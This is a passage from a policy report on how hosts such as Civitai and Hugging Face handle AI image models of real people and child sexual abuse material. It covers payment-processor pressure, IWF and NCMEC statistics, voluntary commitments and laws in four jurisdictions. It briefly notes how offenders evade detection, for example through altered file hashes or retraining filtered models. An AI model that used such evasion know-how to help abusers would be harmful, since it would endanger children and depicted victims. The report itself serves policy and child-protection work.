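The ban on models of real people also covered lawful content, including political satire, harmless fan art and adapters that people had trained on their own faces. A performer who had agreed to a model of herself could not keep it on the site either, because Civitai had no system for confirming her consent.

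Most adult work on Civitai showed invented people, so it did not need anyone's consent. The January ultimatum made no distinction between this work and adult images of real people. There is also little sign that Civitai was hiding adult material behind lenient labels. Ghosh and colleagues ran the bounty pictures through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged sexual, violent or self-harm content in 31% of the bounties that had pictures. Civitai's own ratings had marked 43% of all bounties as adult or graphic. The company was fairly good at recognising explicit pictures. It was harder to establish whether a real person had agreed to appear in them, and removing all adult content would not have solved that problem.

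Payment companies have applied similar pressure over content that doesn't depict real people. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (V, 2026) reports that pixivFANBOX, a service fans use to pay artists, suspended creators over "concerns raised by payment processors". Some of the works involved were years old.

### Should payment companies make these decisions?

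The objection to this way of making rules would apply even if every rule were sensible, because a payment company can effectively ban a kind of lawful expression from commercial websites without holding a consultation, publishing its reasons or hearing from the people affected. 404 Media describes processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what is easily available online. Since October 2026, Civitai's users have been able to appeal the removal of a model through a form on the site, but the form only lets them dispute Civitai's decision. They have no comparable way to challenge a processor's demand. The public can't easily examine that demand either, because Civitai has not named the company that made it.

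Civitai makes this argument forcefully, and it has an obvious interest in directing users' anger at processors instead of itself. Its description of its safety measures as strong is also hard to reconcile with what it had hosted for years.

Defenders of the pressure can argue that voluntary rules did not stop the supply of likeness models from growing, though they may have kept some explicit pictures off the site. Under the old rule, the number of flagged likeness models more than doubled between December 2023 and January 2025. Civitai had filters, notices and a ban on sexual images of real people for much of that time, and journalists had been reporting on the problem since 2023. Once payments were at stake, Civitai removed tens of thousands of likeness models in about a week.

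This is strong evidence that Civitai could have acted earlier and that commercial pressure worked where criticism had not. It does less to justify what the payment processors asked for. By Civitai's account, they originally demanded that it remove adult content, and the ban on real people came later as a condition for talks with other companies. A demand limited to likeness models, with an exception for people who could prove their consent, would have protected the people depicted while burdening everyone else much less.

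The dispute's outcome also gives other hosts little reason to cooperate. Civitai made concessions in April and a much larger one in May, yet its adult site still had no card payments that October. A host in the same position might reasonably conclude that it would be better off finding other ways to take payment from the start.

In October 2025 Civitai announced a plan called deCivitai, under which thousands of communities would run their own versions of the site, each with its own rules, connected by shared software. Civitai said it wanted to prevent any payment company, government or other gatekeeper from shutting them all down. If the plan succeeds, some of those communities could host models of real people again, and a payment company or regulator that wanted the models removed would have to deal with each community separately.

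## Are rules against child sexual abuse material enforced better?

Moderators often can't tell whether an adult agreed to a model of their likeness, but consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Civitai and Hugging Face both ban it, and people who make or share it risk prison. If clear rules and active policing can keep harmful models off public hosts, the effect should be easiest to see for CSAM.

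Laws against CSAM are less uniform for wholly synthetic images than for photographs. In February 2025, Europol supported police from 19 countries in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated CSAM. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25, but Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

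The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to search for CSAM, assess it and get it removed. It has monitored AI-generated material since early 2023, when most of what it saw was simple still images, each showing one child. Some offenders were already using AI to alter photographs of known victims. By July 2024 it had found the first fully synthetic videos, which were jerky and easy to recognise. Its latest full report, *Harm without limits* (2026), describes realistic video as commonplace.

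In January 2026 the charity announced that AI videos of child sexual abuse had risen 26,362% between 2024 and 2025, a figure that Kamachee and colleagues quote. It had found only 13 such videos in 2024, so the percentage corresponds to about 3,440 in 2025. A later count of 3,443 raises the increase to 26,385%. Because the starting number was so small, the percentage mainly reflects how few such videos existed in 2024. The severity of the videos is at least as worrying, since analysts placed 65% of them in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they assessed in 2025.

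Still images have increased more slowly. The charity identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). More children are also reporting sexual images of themselves that they believe someone has faked or altered. A British removal service for under-18s received 420 such reports by early October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (InternetUA, 2026).

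These counts depend on where analysts look and what they can recognise. Analysts label a file as AI-generated only if its source or embedded data indicates this, so they may record some convincing fakes as photographs. They also can't see what people keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted networks. AI material is still a small share of all the CSAM the charity handles.

Offenders use LoRA adapters much as other hobbyists do. The IWF has found free adapters that depict a woman, now in her twenties, as a child at the age when she was abused. In 2024 it reported that one person had shared links to models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe that person is still active. In December 2025 they examined a single dark web forum and found 202 models. Some depicted identified victims, and others child actors, influencers or young sports stars.

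The rewards are also similar to those in other hobbyist communities. On dark web forums, makers mostly give their work away and gain a reputation for it. Members of one forum had thanked a prolific maker more than 3,000 times. On the ordinary web, people are more likely to sell images, and some advertise courses in making them.

Offenders prefer open-weight models because no company sees what they ask for. The charity's analysts have watched forum users warn each other against online services such as Grok, fearing that the company could identify them, and some forums ban members who try these services. This is good evidence that the risk of arrest changes behaviour, but that risk also gives offenders a reason to use models that nobody can monitor. Some may take the risk anyway. In January 2026, one forum user shared 16 images and said they came from Grok. Three met the UK's criminal threshold,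 though the charity could not confirm which tool had made them.

### What the American figures count

American companies send reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the 2025 total, the newest full-year figure, has nothing to do with AI-generated images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives this breakdown, with numbers as rounded minimums.

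| Reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| From Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Some AI connection, but not enough detail to say what | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
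| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |

Amazon searched its AI training data for known abuse images and reported the matches it found. The reporting form had only one box for "Generative AI", so these reports looked the same as reports of newly generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that none of the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated images. Many did not concern CSAM at all. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who said the company deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced many false positives.

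For about six months, news reports and a press release for a Senate bill attributed the surge to AI-generated CSAM. Pfefferkorn, who studies the subject at Stanford, concluded in January 2026 that reports of such material were rare. The breakdown published two months later only partly supports this. About 7,000 reports described people generating or possessing the material, but another 175,000 described people trying to make it or using AI tools on existing abuse files.

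Companies also often fail to label reported material as AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled just over 11,000 reported images and videos this way, while NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000. Both numbers are small compared with the 61.8 million files of all kinds that NCMEC received in 2025 alone. But AI-generated CSAM can harm individual children directly. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders targeted with it in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

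The American figures are a poor measure of the use of hobbyists' models, because they mostly come from companies that can see what their users do. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't generate a report. A rise in the total may therefore show that online services are detecting more, while the use of downloaded models could be rising or falling without appearing in the figures.

### Safety by Design and Civitai's results

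In April 2024, Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human launched a set of voluntary commitments called Safety by Design. Companies that sign agree to keep CSAM out of their training data and to test their models as far as the law allows. Those that host other people's models also agree to minimise hosting models that can generate CSAM and to remove any built for that purpose.

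Thorn (2025) lists eleven signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Civitai. Hugging Face is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, whose Wan and Flux models are popular with hobbyists. The signatories report their own progress, and Thorn does not verify their figures.

Civitai's reports describe enforcement in unusual detail for a model host. The table combines two updates from Thorn with the annual report by Portnoff and Simpson (2025), *Safety by Design*. Every model in the table had been optimised to produce CSAM.

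| Date of figures | Uploads blocked since April 2024 | Models removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Over 400 | About 5 to 10 a month |
| January 2025 | Not given | 183 in total |
| April 2025 | 380 | 258 in total |

The number of blocked uploads is a running total, so it should not have fallen. Civitai presumably corrected it or changed what it counted. Removals sped up, from no more than 10 a month to an average of about 21 a month over the whole year. Civitai may have got better at finding such models, or people may have uploaded more of them.

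Civitai adds the hash of each model it removes to a list, checks new uploads against the list and searches its existing catalogue every day. Many of the blocked uploads were therefore probably copies of files that moderators had already seen. A new or altered file would have a different hash and could get through. Even so, Hugging Face appears to have done less when users uploaded thousands of likeness models there that Civitai had deleted.

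Thorn also keeps a shared list of models that it has verified as built for CSAM, so one company can block a file that another has found. Invoke, an image-generation software company, uses this list on its online service and says nobody has ever tried to upload a listed model there. People who have such files may avoid companies that check for them.

People sought CSAM on Civitai, a mainstream site, even though CSAM is clearly illegal and the company could report their accounts. By October 2024, Civitai's filters had caught about 100,000 prompts that seemed to seek CSAM, though one person could have written many of them. The company also checked the pictures people uploaded to train adapters and reported 74 instances of CSAM to the authorities.

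Very few people openly offered models for this purpose. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors in their data, which ran to December 2024. The same data included 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which Civitai still allowed. This contrast is the best evidence that a clear, enforced rule can reduce the number of banned models in a public catalogue.

Civitai may still have hosted some of these models, since an uploader could disguise one in its listing. Civitai's removals show that people did upload some. Its moderators may not deserve all the credit, since uploaders risked arrest as well as losing an account.

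Enforcement was worse on Hugging Face, although its prohibition was no less clear. The AI Forensics experiment there received about 50 requests for sexual images of apparent children in one week, and the site had earlier hosted, for nearly five months, a model that generated sexual images of a teenage-looking actress.

Even Civitai had not done everything it promised. Portnoff and Simpson note that it did not test new models for this ability before hosting them, and had not yet begun checking uploaded images against verified lists of known CSAM. Civitai told them it was seeking a licence for the necessary software.

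### LAION-5B and the models already in use

Developers can also act much earlier, when they choose their training data. LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, consists of links to captioned images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to CSAM, and child-protection organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of the images. LAION, the German nonprofit that made the dataset, took it down. In August 2024, it released a new version after removing more than 2,000 suspect links.

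The cleaned version can help developers who train new models, but it doesn't change existing models. Portnoff and Simpson report that in November 2024 an early version of Stable Diffusion was still the most popular base model among offenders on dark web sites devoted to child abuse. Civitai still hosted it, and Hawkins and colleagues report that it had over 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face around that time.

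Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with CSAM, and many lawful adapters and programs depend on the model, which helps explain why hosts were slow to remove it. Civitai instead modified some of the versions running on its own computers, adding a component that suppresses the harmful ability. It hoped to extend this to the rest of the model family.

Even if developers remove every abuse image from the training data, a model may still be able to produce CSAM, because it can combine what it learned separately from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. The Safety by Design commitments therefore ask developers to address the risk of having both kinds of material in the same training data.

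Cretu and colleagues (2025) examined the more drastic measure of removing all pictures of children from an image model's training data. To stay within the law, they tested whether models could produce a harmless substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses. The available detection tools missed some of the children in the data, and a model trained on what remained needed only slightly more attempts to produce the substitute than a model trained on unfiltered data. Even if the filter had been perfect, further training could restore the ability. Filtering also made the models worse at producing ordinary pictures of children. They concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

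That conclusion is about what a determined person can do. Stable Diffusion 2.x showed that most hobbyists may not bother to restore what a developer has filtered out if they already have a model they prefer. People who want CSAM are probably more persistent than the average hobbyist, and they can still use the older models. A filter could still make a new model less attractive to them, but it would be a mistake to treat that model as safe.

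### Why hosts and researchers can't simply test

A host can legally test whether an image editor will undress adults by giving it an AI-generated picture of an invented adult. A similar test for CSAM could be a crime if the editor produced it. Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that US federal law prohibits creating CSAM or attempting to, even for safety tests.

Developers therefore test for the problem only in limited ways. Google wrote more than 19,000 prompts for its child-safety tests and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, within what it considered the legal limits. Meta believes its own testing is highly effective. Outside researchers would struggle to check such claims because the same laws apply to them. They can use harmless substitutes, as Cretu and colleagues did, but these may not behave exactly like the real thing.

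The restriction is a particular problem for model hosts because they receive far more models than any developer releases. Civitai has experimented with running uploaded models on a fixed set of prompts and automatically scanning the results. It blamed hardware limits for not using the system more widely, so the law is not the only obstacle. Even in lawful tests, age would be hard to judge. Metaphysic, a film-effects company that signed the commitments, says its software detects sexual content with about 95% accuracy but is generally worse at estimating age.

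The UK government has moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF test whether models can generate CSAM. This would allow independent experts to check developers' claims without each company taking the legal risk. Other countries could do the same without making CSAM legal for anyone else to create. Testing would be most useful before a model's release, while the developer can still change every copy.

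### Public hosts and private exchange

Public hosts probably do openly offer fewer models for making child sexual abuse material than they used to. The best evidence comes from Civitai, where removals increased and outside researchers found no openly advertised models of photorealistic minors. But nobody measured Civitai's catalogue in the same way before and after it signed the commitments. There is even less evidence for Hugging Face, which has not published comparable figures through Thorn.

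Offenders continued to exchange models privately throughout. More than a year and a half after Safety by Design began, they could still share them on the dark web forum with 202 models. Some of this trade is older than the commitments, so hosts may not have pushed all of it there. The IWF also believes that many more models exist than it can see.

Still, 202 models on a hidden forum are much harder for a casual user to find than tens of thousands in a searchable catalogue. A newcomer has to find the forum, get in and accept a serious risk of arrest. Those barriers probably keep some people out, but they do little to protect the victims whose likenesses are already there. Members can also get base models from ordinary public hosts, where the files have many lawful uses and downloading them attracts no suspicion.

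## What do laws require of model hosts?

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to people who share images or to the sites that display them. Model hosts don't fit neatly into either category. The table groups the main laws by who must comply with them.

| Who | Main laws |
|---|---|
| Someone who makes or shares an image | US Take It Down Act (sharing only), EU Directive 2024/1385, UK Sexual Offences Act, Australian Criminal Code |
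| A site that displays it | Take It Down Act's removal duty, EU Digital Services Act, the UK's and Australia's Online Safety Acts |
| A nudify app | EU AI Act's nudification ban, UK offences on nudification tools |
| A model developer | The nudification ban, if the developer releases a complete system; Arkansas Act 827 |
| A model host | Digital Services Act, Australia's standard for model distribution platforms; other duties are less certain |

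One company can appear in several rows. Civitai displays images, stores models and runs its own image generator, so more of these rules apply to it than to a site that only stores files.

In early 2024, Gorwa and Veale described model hosts as being in "a sort of regulatory vacuum", because platform laws dealt with content and AI laws dealt with the people who build or use systems. Since then, Australia has written rules that specifically name model hosts and the EU has banned some of the tools they host, but much of the gap remains.

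### The United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. This includes AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or that the publication did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. The Act does not make it a crime to generate an image and keep it, or to publish a model.

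Since May 2026, "covered platforms" have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which applies mainly to services that primarily provide a forum for user content. Civitai's image galleries fit that description well. Hugging Face is a harder case because its users mostly share models, datasets and code.

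Even if a model host is a covered platform, its removal duty covers only images. A woman could have a fake nude of herself removed from a model's page, but the host could still let users download the adapter that made the image. The domain seizures of June 2026 relied on the Act's criminal provisions and concerned sites that published images, so they did not test whether a model host is a covered platform.

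Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 applies to developers whose technology lacks reasonable safeguards. A person who trains an adapter might count as a developer, but a company that only stores the adapter is less clearly one. It is also hard to say which safeguards are reasonable for an open-weight model, because users can remove many of them after downloading it.

The main obstacle to suing an American host is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A stored adapter seems to fit this protection well, because a user made the file and the host only passes it on.

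A service can lose its immunity if it helps create what makes the content unlawful. In a 2008 case, a federal appeals court held that the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com was not immune for requiring users to answer questions about characteristics such as their sex, but was immune for what users wrote in an open text box. A general model library resembles the text box. Civitai's old leaderboard for makers of celebrity models encouraged users more than a general library does, but probably not enough on its own for the company to lose its immunity.

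Demos are harder to classify. The host's computers produce the image, so the woman depicted could argue that the host helped create it. The host could reply that one user wrote the request, another supplied the adapter, and its computers processed the request like any other. No court is known to have decided this question for a model host.

Section 230 does not protect hosts from federal criminal law, including the laws on CSAM, or from intellectual property claims. Appeals courts disagree about whether those claims include the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name or likeness. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, decided in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that they do. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, limits the exception to federal intellectual property law. A woman whose likeness appears in an adapter may therefore have a stronger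 case against the host in Pennsylvania than in California.

Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so Arkansas could have trouble applying Act 827 to a company that only stores other people's models, even if its courts read "developer" broadly.

### Notices, crimes and personal data in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that users store with it, provided the host doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. Hosts don't have to search everything they store, but they must give people an easy way to report illegal content, decide on each report carefully and explain their decisions to the users affected.

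A report counts as giving a host knowledge only if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. A report of a fake nude that includes a statement from the woman depicted will often meet that standard. It is much less clear that an adapter trained on her clothed photographs is illegal, because the file contains no pictures and people can use it to make harmless portraits.

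According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publishing the audit of Spaces in July 2026. Whether that gave the company knowledge in the legal sense depends on how specifically the researchers identified individual Spaces. A general warning that many image editors lack filters would probably not be enough.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, but the law also counts visitors without accounts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

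Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, deals with individuals. It requires EU countries to make it a crime, by June 2027, to produce or alter material that appears to show someone in sexually explicit activity and then make it public without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The rule may not cover a fake nude in which nobody is engaged in a sexual act, or an image that its maker sends to one friend. It is also unclear whether it covers someone who publishes a fake that another person made. Some national laws already go further.

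Data protection law may be a stronger tool against likeness models than any of these rules. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model designed to reproduce personal data about someone in its training material cannot count as anonymous. It gave the example of a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. By the same reasoning, a likeness adapter contains personal data about the person it depicts.

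A year later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* on an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It held that the marketplace displaying the advertisement was itself responsible for the personal data in it, should have checked for sensitive data before publication, and could not rely on the usual protection for hosts. If courts applied this to model hosts, Hugging Face might have to check some likeness models before publishing them instead of waiting for a complaint. But the advertisement was readable, and nobody can read a person's sex life or health in the weights of an adapter made from ordinary photographs. No court has decided whether the ruling applies to such models.

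### What the nudification ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that make CSAM. The new provisions, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), set different tests for providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system.

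A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended for this purpose. Supplying a general system also breaks it if both of these conditions hold:

- Making such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

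A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Someone who uses an unfiltered editor for ordinary work does not break it, even if the editor's provider does.

A general image editor without safeguards can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody advertises it for nudity. The AI Forensics tests closely fit the ban's wording. The outcome was reproducible, since most of the leading models complied with a plain instruction, and visitors' requests make misuse easy to foresee. Bouchaud and Semenzin themselves draw no legal conclusions. Before the ban, Kamachee and colleagues had used similar language, arguing that developers who release capable video models without adequate safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced.

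The law allows imperfect safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the law that added the ban, lists options such as cleaning the training data, filtering requests and outputs, and handling complaints. It treats such measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, expected the cost to be minimal because most providers already had protections, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. She may be right about companies such as Google and OpenAI, but few of the Spaces that AI Forensics examined had any such protection in their code.

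The provider of a Space is most likely the person who built it. However, under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A start-up's free demo would qualify, but a student's weekend project might not, and regulators have not yet said how they will distinguish the two.

The ban probably doesn't cover a downloadable adapter uploaded on its own. It applies to AI systems, and according to the preamble to the original AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An adapter is even less complete than a model, since it needs a base model to do anything. Someone who bundles the adapter with a ready-to-use program would have a much weaker defence.

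The AI Act's general exception for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices, and the preamble to the ban refers directly to open-source releases. Under that preamble, providers should correct misuse as far as is reasonable given how they distributed the system. Developers can't fix copies they no longer control, but they can improve the next version.

For developers of complete systems, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Training a new adapter on a set of photographs seems to count, while changing a line of code to turn off a filter does not seem to. A filter like the one Stability AI released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 would therefore probably be inadequate by itself. Loading an adapter that someone else trained, which is how many hobbyists make these images, falls somewhere in between.

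**A host that runs a demo** could be a provider if it offers the system under its own name. Civitai's built-in generator fits this description, since the company chooses which models to run, supplies the interface and charges for the results. A Space on Hugging Face usually carries the name of the user who built it. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe undressing tools there as "hosted and powered directly by Hugging Face". Supplying the computers goes beyond storage, but it does not clearly make the company a provider. Hugging Face would be a prohibited deployer only if it ran the Space to make such images.

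Hugging Face might instead count as a distributor, a business that passes on systems other people have made. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but does not mention later distribution. The AI Act also leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules unchanged. The ban therefore most plausibly affects Hugging Face through reports that a Space is illegal because it breaches the ban. Anyone can make such a report, and the company risks liability if it knows about the breach and leaves the Space running. No court has ruled on this interpretation.

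The ban also leaves out several kinds of abuse because the European Union limits it to realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It usually would not cover an image editor that puts a colleague in a bikini or produces degrading images in which the person stays clothed. It also exempts cartoonish images and changes to the background of an existing nude, because these changes do not expose more of the body.

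A system built to make intimate images can remain legal if it has a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. The law therefore gives hosts such as Civitai a reason to develop a consent procedure, which Civitai lacked when it banned real people's likenesses.

It also reduces the legal risk for people who test models for CSAM. The preamble lists testing a system's compliance with the ban as a legitimate activity where national law allows the defence of acting with a right to do so. It doesn't protect researchers in countries without that defence.

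### Enforcing the ban

The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky explains that for small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so an app maker with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

A company can't avoid the ban just by moving outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the ban still covers providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. But regulators may struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous operator in another country.

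National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and people can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Tech Policy Press reported in mid-2026 that the authorities still lacked some of the powers they needed.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps. It did not name a model host, partly because its supervision under the Act focuses on the largest platforms, while national regulators deal with most others. Another reason is that most people find these apps through services like the four it asked.

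One day after the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the operators of those nine sites had not withdrawn in advance, even though they had known the date for months.

The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final version could in practice settle some of the questions about adapters and demos, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

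### The United Kingdom

British criminal law now applies to most of the people involved in making a sexual deepfake. Sharing one without consent has been a specific offence in England and Wales since January 2024. Since early 2026 it has also been an offence to create one of an adult, or to ask someone else to. A person who posts a request on a message board can therefore commit a crime even if nobody answers it.

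Newer offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 cover the tools that generate purported intimate images. The Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes these generators as nudification tools. An app sold for undressing people is the obvious target. Courts have yet to decide how the offences apply to a likeness adapter that can make ordinary portraits just as easily, or to a host that has not been told what a file is for.

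The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed a separate offence for tools made to produce CSAM. The offence covered possessing such a tool as well as making or supplying it, so it could apply to someone who downloads an adapter and never shares it. The maximum sentence was five years. Ministers often bring new offences into force some time after Parliament passes them, so a bill or police guidance alone doesn't show that prosecutions can begin.

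Hosts also have duties under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires services that let users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and to remove such material quickly once they know about it. The Act's definition of content includes data of any kind, so a model file can qualify. If supplying a particular file is a crime, the file could count as illegal content, but this reasoning is also untested.

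### Australia

Australia has the clearest rule for hosts. An industry standard under its Online Safety Act, in effect since December 2024, sets duties specifically for model distribution platforms. The maximum penalty for breaking such a standard is A$49.5 million.

The eSafety regulator used this standard to persuade Hugging Face to change its terms in November 2025, without a fine. The change shows that a government can require a host to deal with risks from models as well as with illegal pictures. But because the matter never reached a court, no judge has examined how much a host must do to comply.

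The standard does not cover sexual images of adults, but eSafety can order a person or service to remove these images, usually within 24 hours, and can ask a court to penalise people who post them. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of several women. Sharing such images is also a federal crime with a maximum sentence of six years, or seven if the sharer also made the image.

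### One adapter in four legal systems

Suppose a user uploads an adapter, trained on clothed photographs of a particular woman, that generates images of her. Another user loads it into a demo on the same host and makes a realistic nude image of her. A third posts the image on social media, knowing that it is fake and that she never agreed to it. Everyone involved is an adult. In the table, "undecided" means no court is known to have settled the point.

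| | United States | EU | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader of the adapter | No offence under the Take It Down Act; a publicity claim is possible | Probably outside the nudification ban; data protection claim possible (undecided) | May have supplied an illegal tool (undecided) | No specific federal offence for an adult's likeness |
| Person who makes the image | No offence under the Take It Down Act; state law may differ | May break the ban on use (undecided) | Commits an offence | Commits an offence in some states |
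| Person who shares it | Commits a federal crime if the harm test is met | Depends on national law | Commits an offence | Commits a federal crime and risks a civil penalty |
| Host, for the adapter | Probably immune from most civil claims | Must act on a report if the file is clearly illegal | Must remove it if it is illegal content (undecided) | The standard does not cover it |
| Host, for the demo | Immunity undecided | Must act on a report; its status as a provider is undecided | Undecided | The standard covers the risk of CSAM, not this image |

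The EU entry for the person who makes the image is uncertain because the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes people who use a system for a purely personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer. The European Commission says the new ban covers use in the EU but does not mention this exclusion. If the exclusion applies, a man who makes a nude image of his neighbour for himself does not break the AI Act, and she has to rely on national criminal law.

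The social media site that displays the picture has the clearest duties of any company in the example. In the US it must remove the image within 48 hours of the woman's request, and in the other three places it must act once it has a valid report or order. None of those requests would affect the adapter. To get that removed, she would have to find out that it exists and which host has it, then make a separate complaint. In most of these places, she could not be sure that the host had to remove it.

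If she were 15, the picture would be CSAM in all four places, and making it would be a crime as well as sharing it. Section 230 would not protect an American host from federal prosecution, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the host acted knowingly. The Australian standard would cover the demo, and Hugging Face would have to enforce its own terms against a user who had done nothing to reduce the risk.

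## Do bans reduce the spread of harmful capability or only move it?

People who disagree about whether bans work are often talking about different results. A ban on harmful models could change at least five things.

| What a ban could change | What researchers have measured | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files in existence | Public copies on other hosts | Copies on private computers and in closed groups |
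| Files that are easy to find | Removals from Civitai, and copies on Hugging Face and an archive site | How long an ordinary person takes to find a working model, before and after a ban |
| Number of users | Posts and contributors on three sites after Mr. Deepfakes closed | People who download models and make images at home |
| Quality of new tools | How hobbyists treated one filtered base model, Stable Diffusion 2.x | Whether makers train fewer or worse models after losing a host |
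| Victims | Cases that schools, police and charities hear about | The number of victims before and after a host's ban |

A ban can increase the number of public copies of a model while reducing the number of people who use it. If archivists put three copies of a deleted adapter online, there are three public files where there was one, but fewer people may use the adapter because none of the copies is easy to find.

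Harm to victims is the most important outcome and the one researchers know least about. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 of students using AI tools to make sexual images of classmates, with at least 600 identified victims. These figures include only the cases that came to light, and they don't show whether any ban made a difference.

### The Civitai calculation

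Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 likeness models on Civitai at the end of 2024. After Civitai banned such models in May 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had identified only 197 the previous December. The obvious sums are easy to do:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Copies on Hugging Face ÷ Civitai models in December 2024 | 5,000 ÷ 34,439 = 14.5% |
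| Copies on Hugging Face ÷ models Civitai reportedly deleted | 5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10% |
| Copies on Hugging Face ÷ the earlier count there | 5,000 ÷ 197 = about 25 |

We cannot safely conclude either that between 10% and 15% of the models moved or that Hugging Face's collection grew 25-fold.

The count of 197 came from a narrow search by base-model name that excluded little-used models. The archivists gave their copies bland names, so the same search in July 2025 might have missed nearly all of the copies. The December search could also have missed likeness models that were already there.

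The percentages cover only the copies that the reporter could trace on one host. Someone who downloaded a model in 2023 already had it when the ban came, and no count includes that private copy.

A true displacement rate would be the number of different models that reappeared because of the ban, divided by the number that Civitai removed. The number removed is roughly known, but the number that reappeared because of the ban is not, and some people would have copied models to Hugging Face anyway. 404 Media matched the 5,000 copies to deleted originals, so they show that models moved, but not what share of the removed models did.

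Even an accurate count of files would not measure how much they are used. Civitai's "Celebrity" models were downloaded 14.9 million times in about 26 months, or about 570,000 times a month. The 197 models on Hugging Face together had about 78,000 downloads a month in December 2024. If the ban had moved all of Civitai's demand elsewhere, other sources would have had to supply more than half a million extra downloads a month, but no study has checked whether they did.

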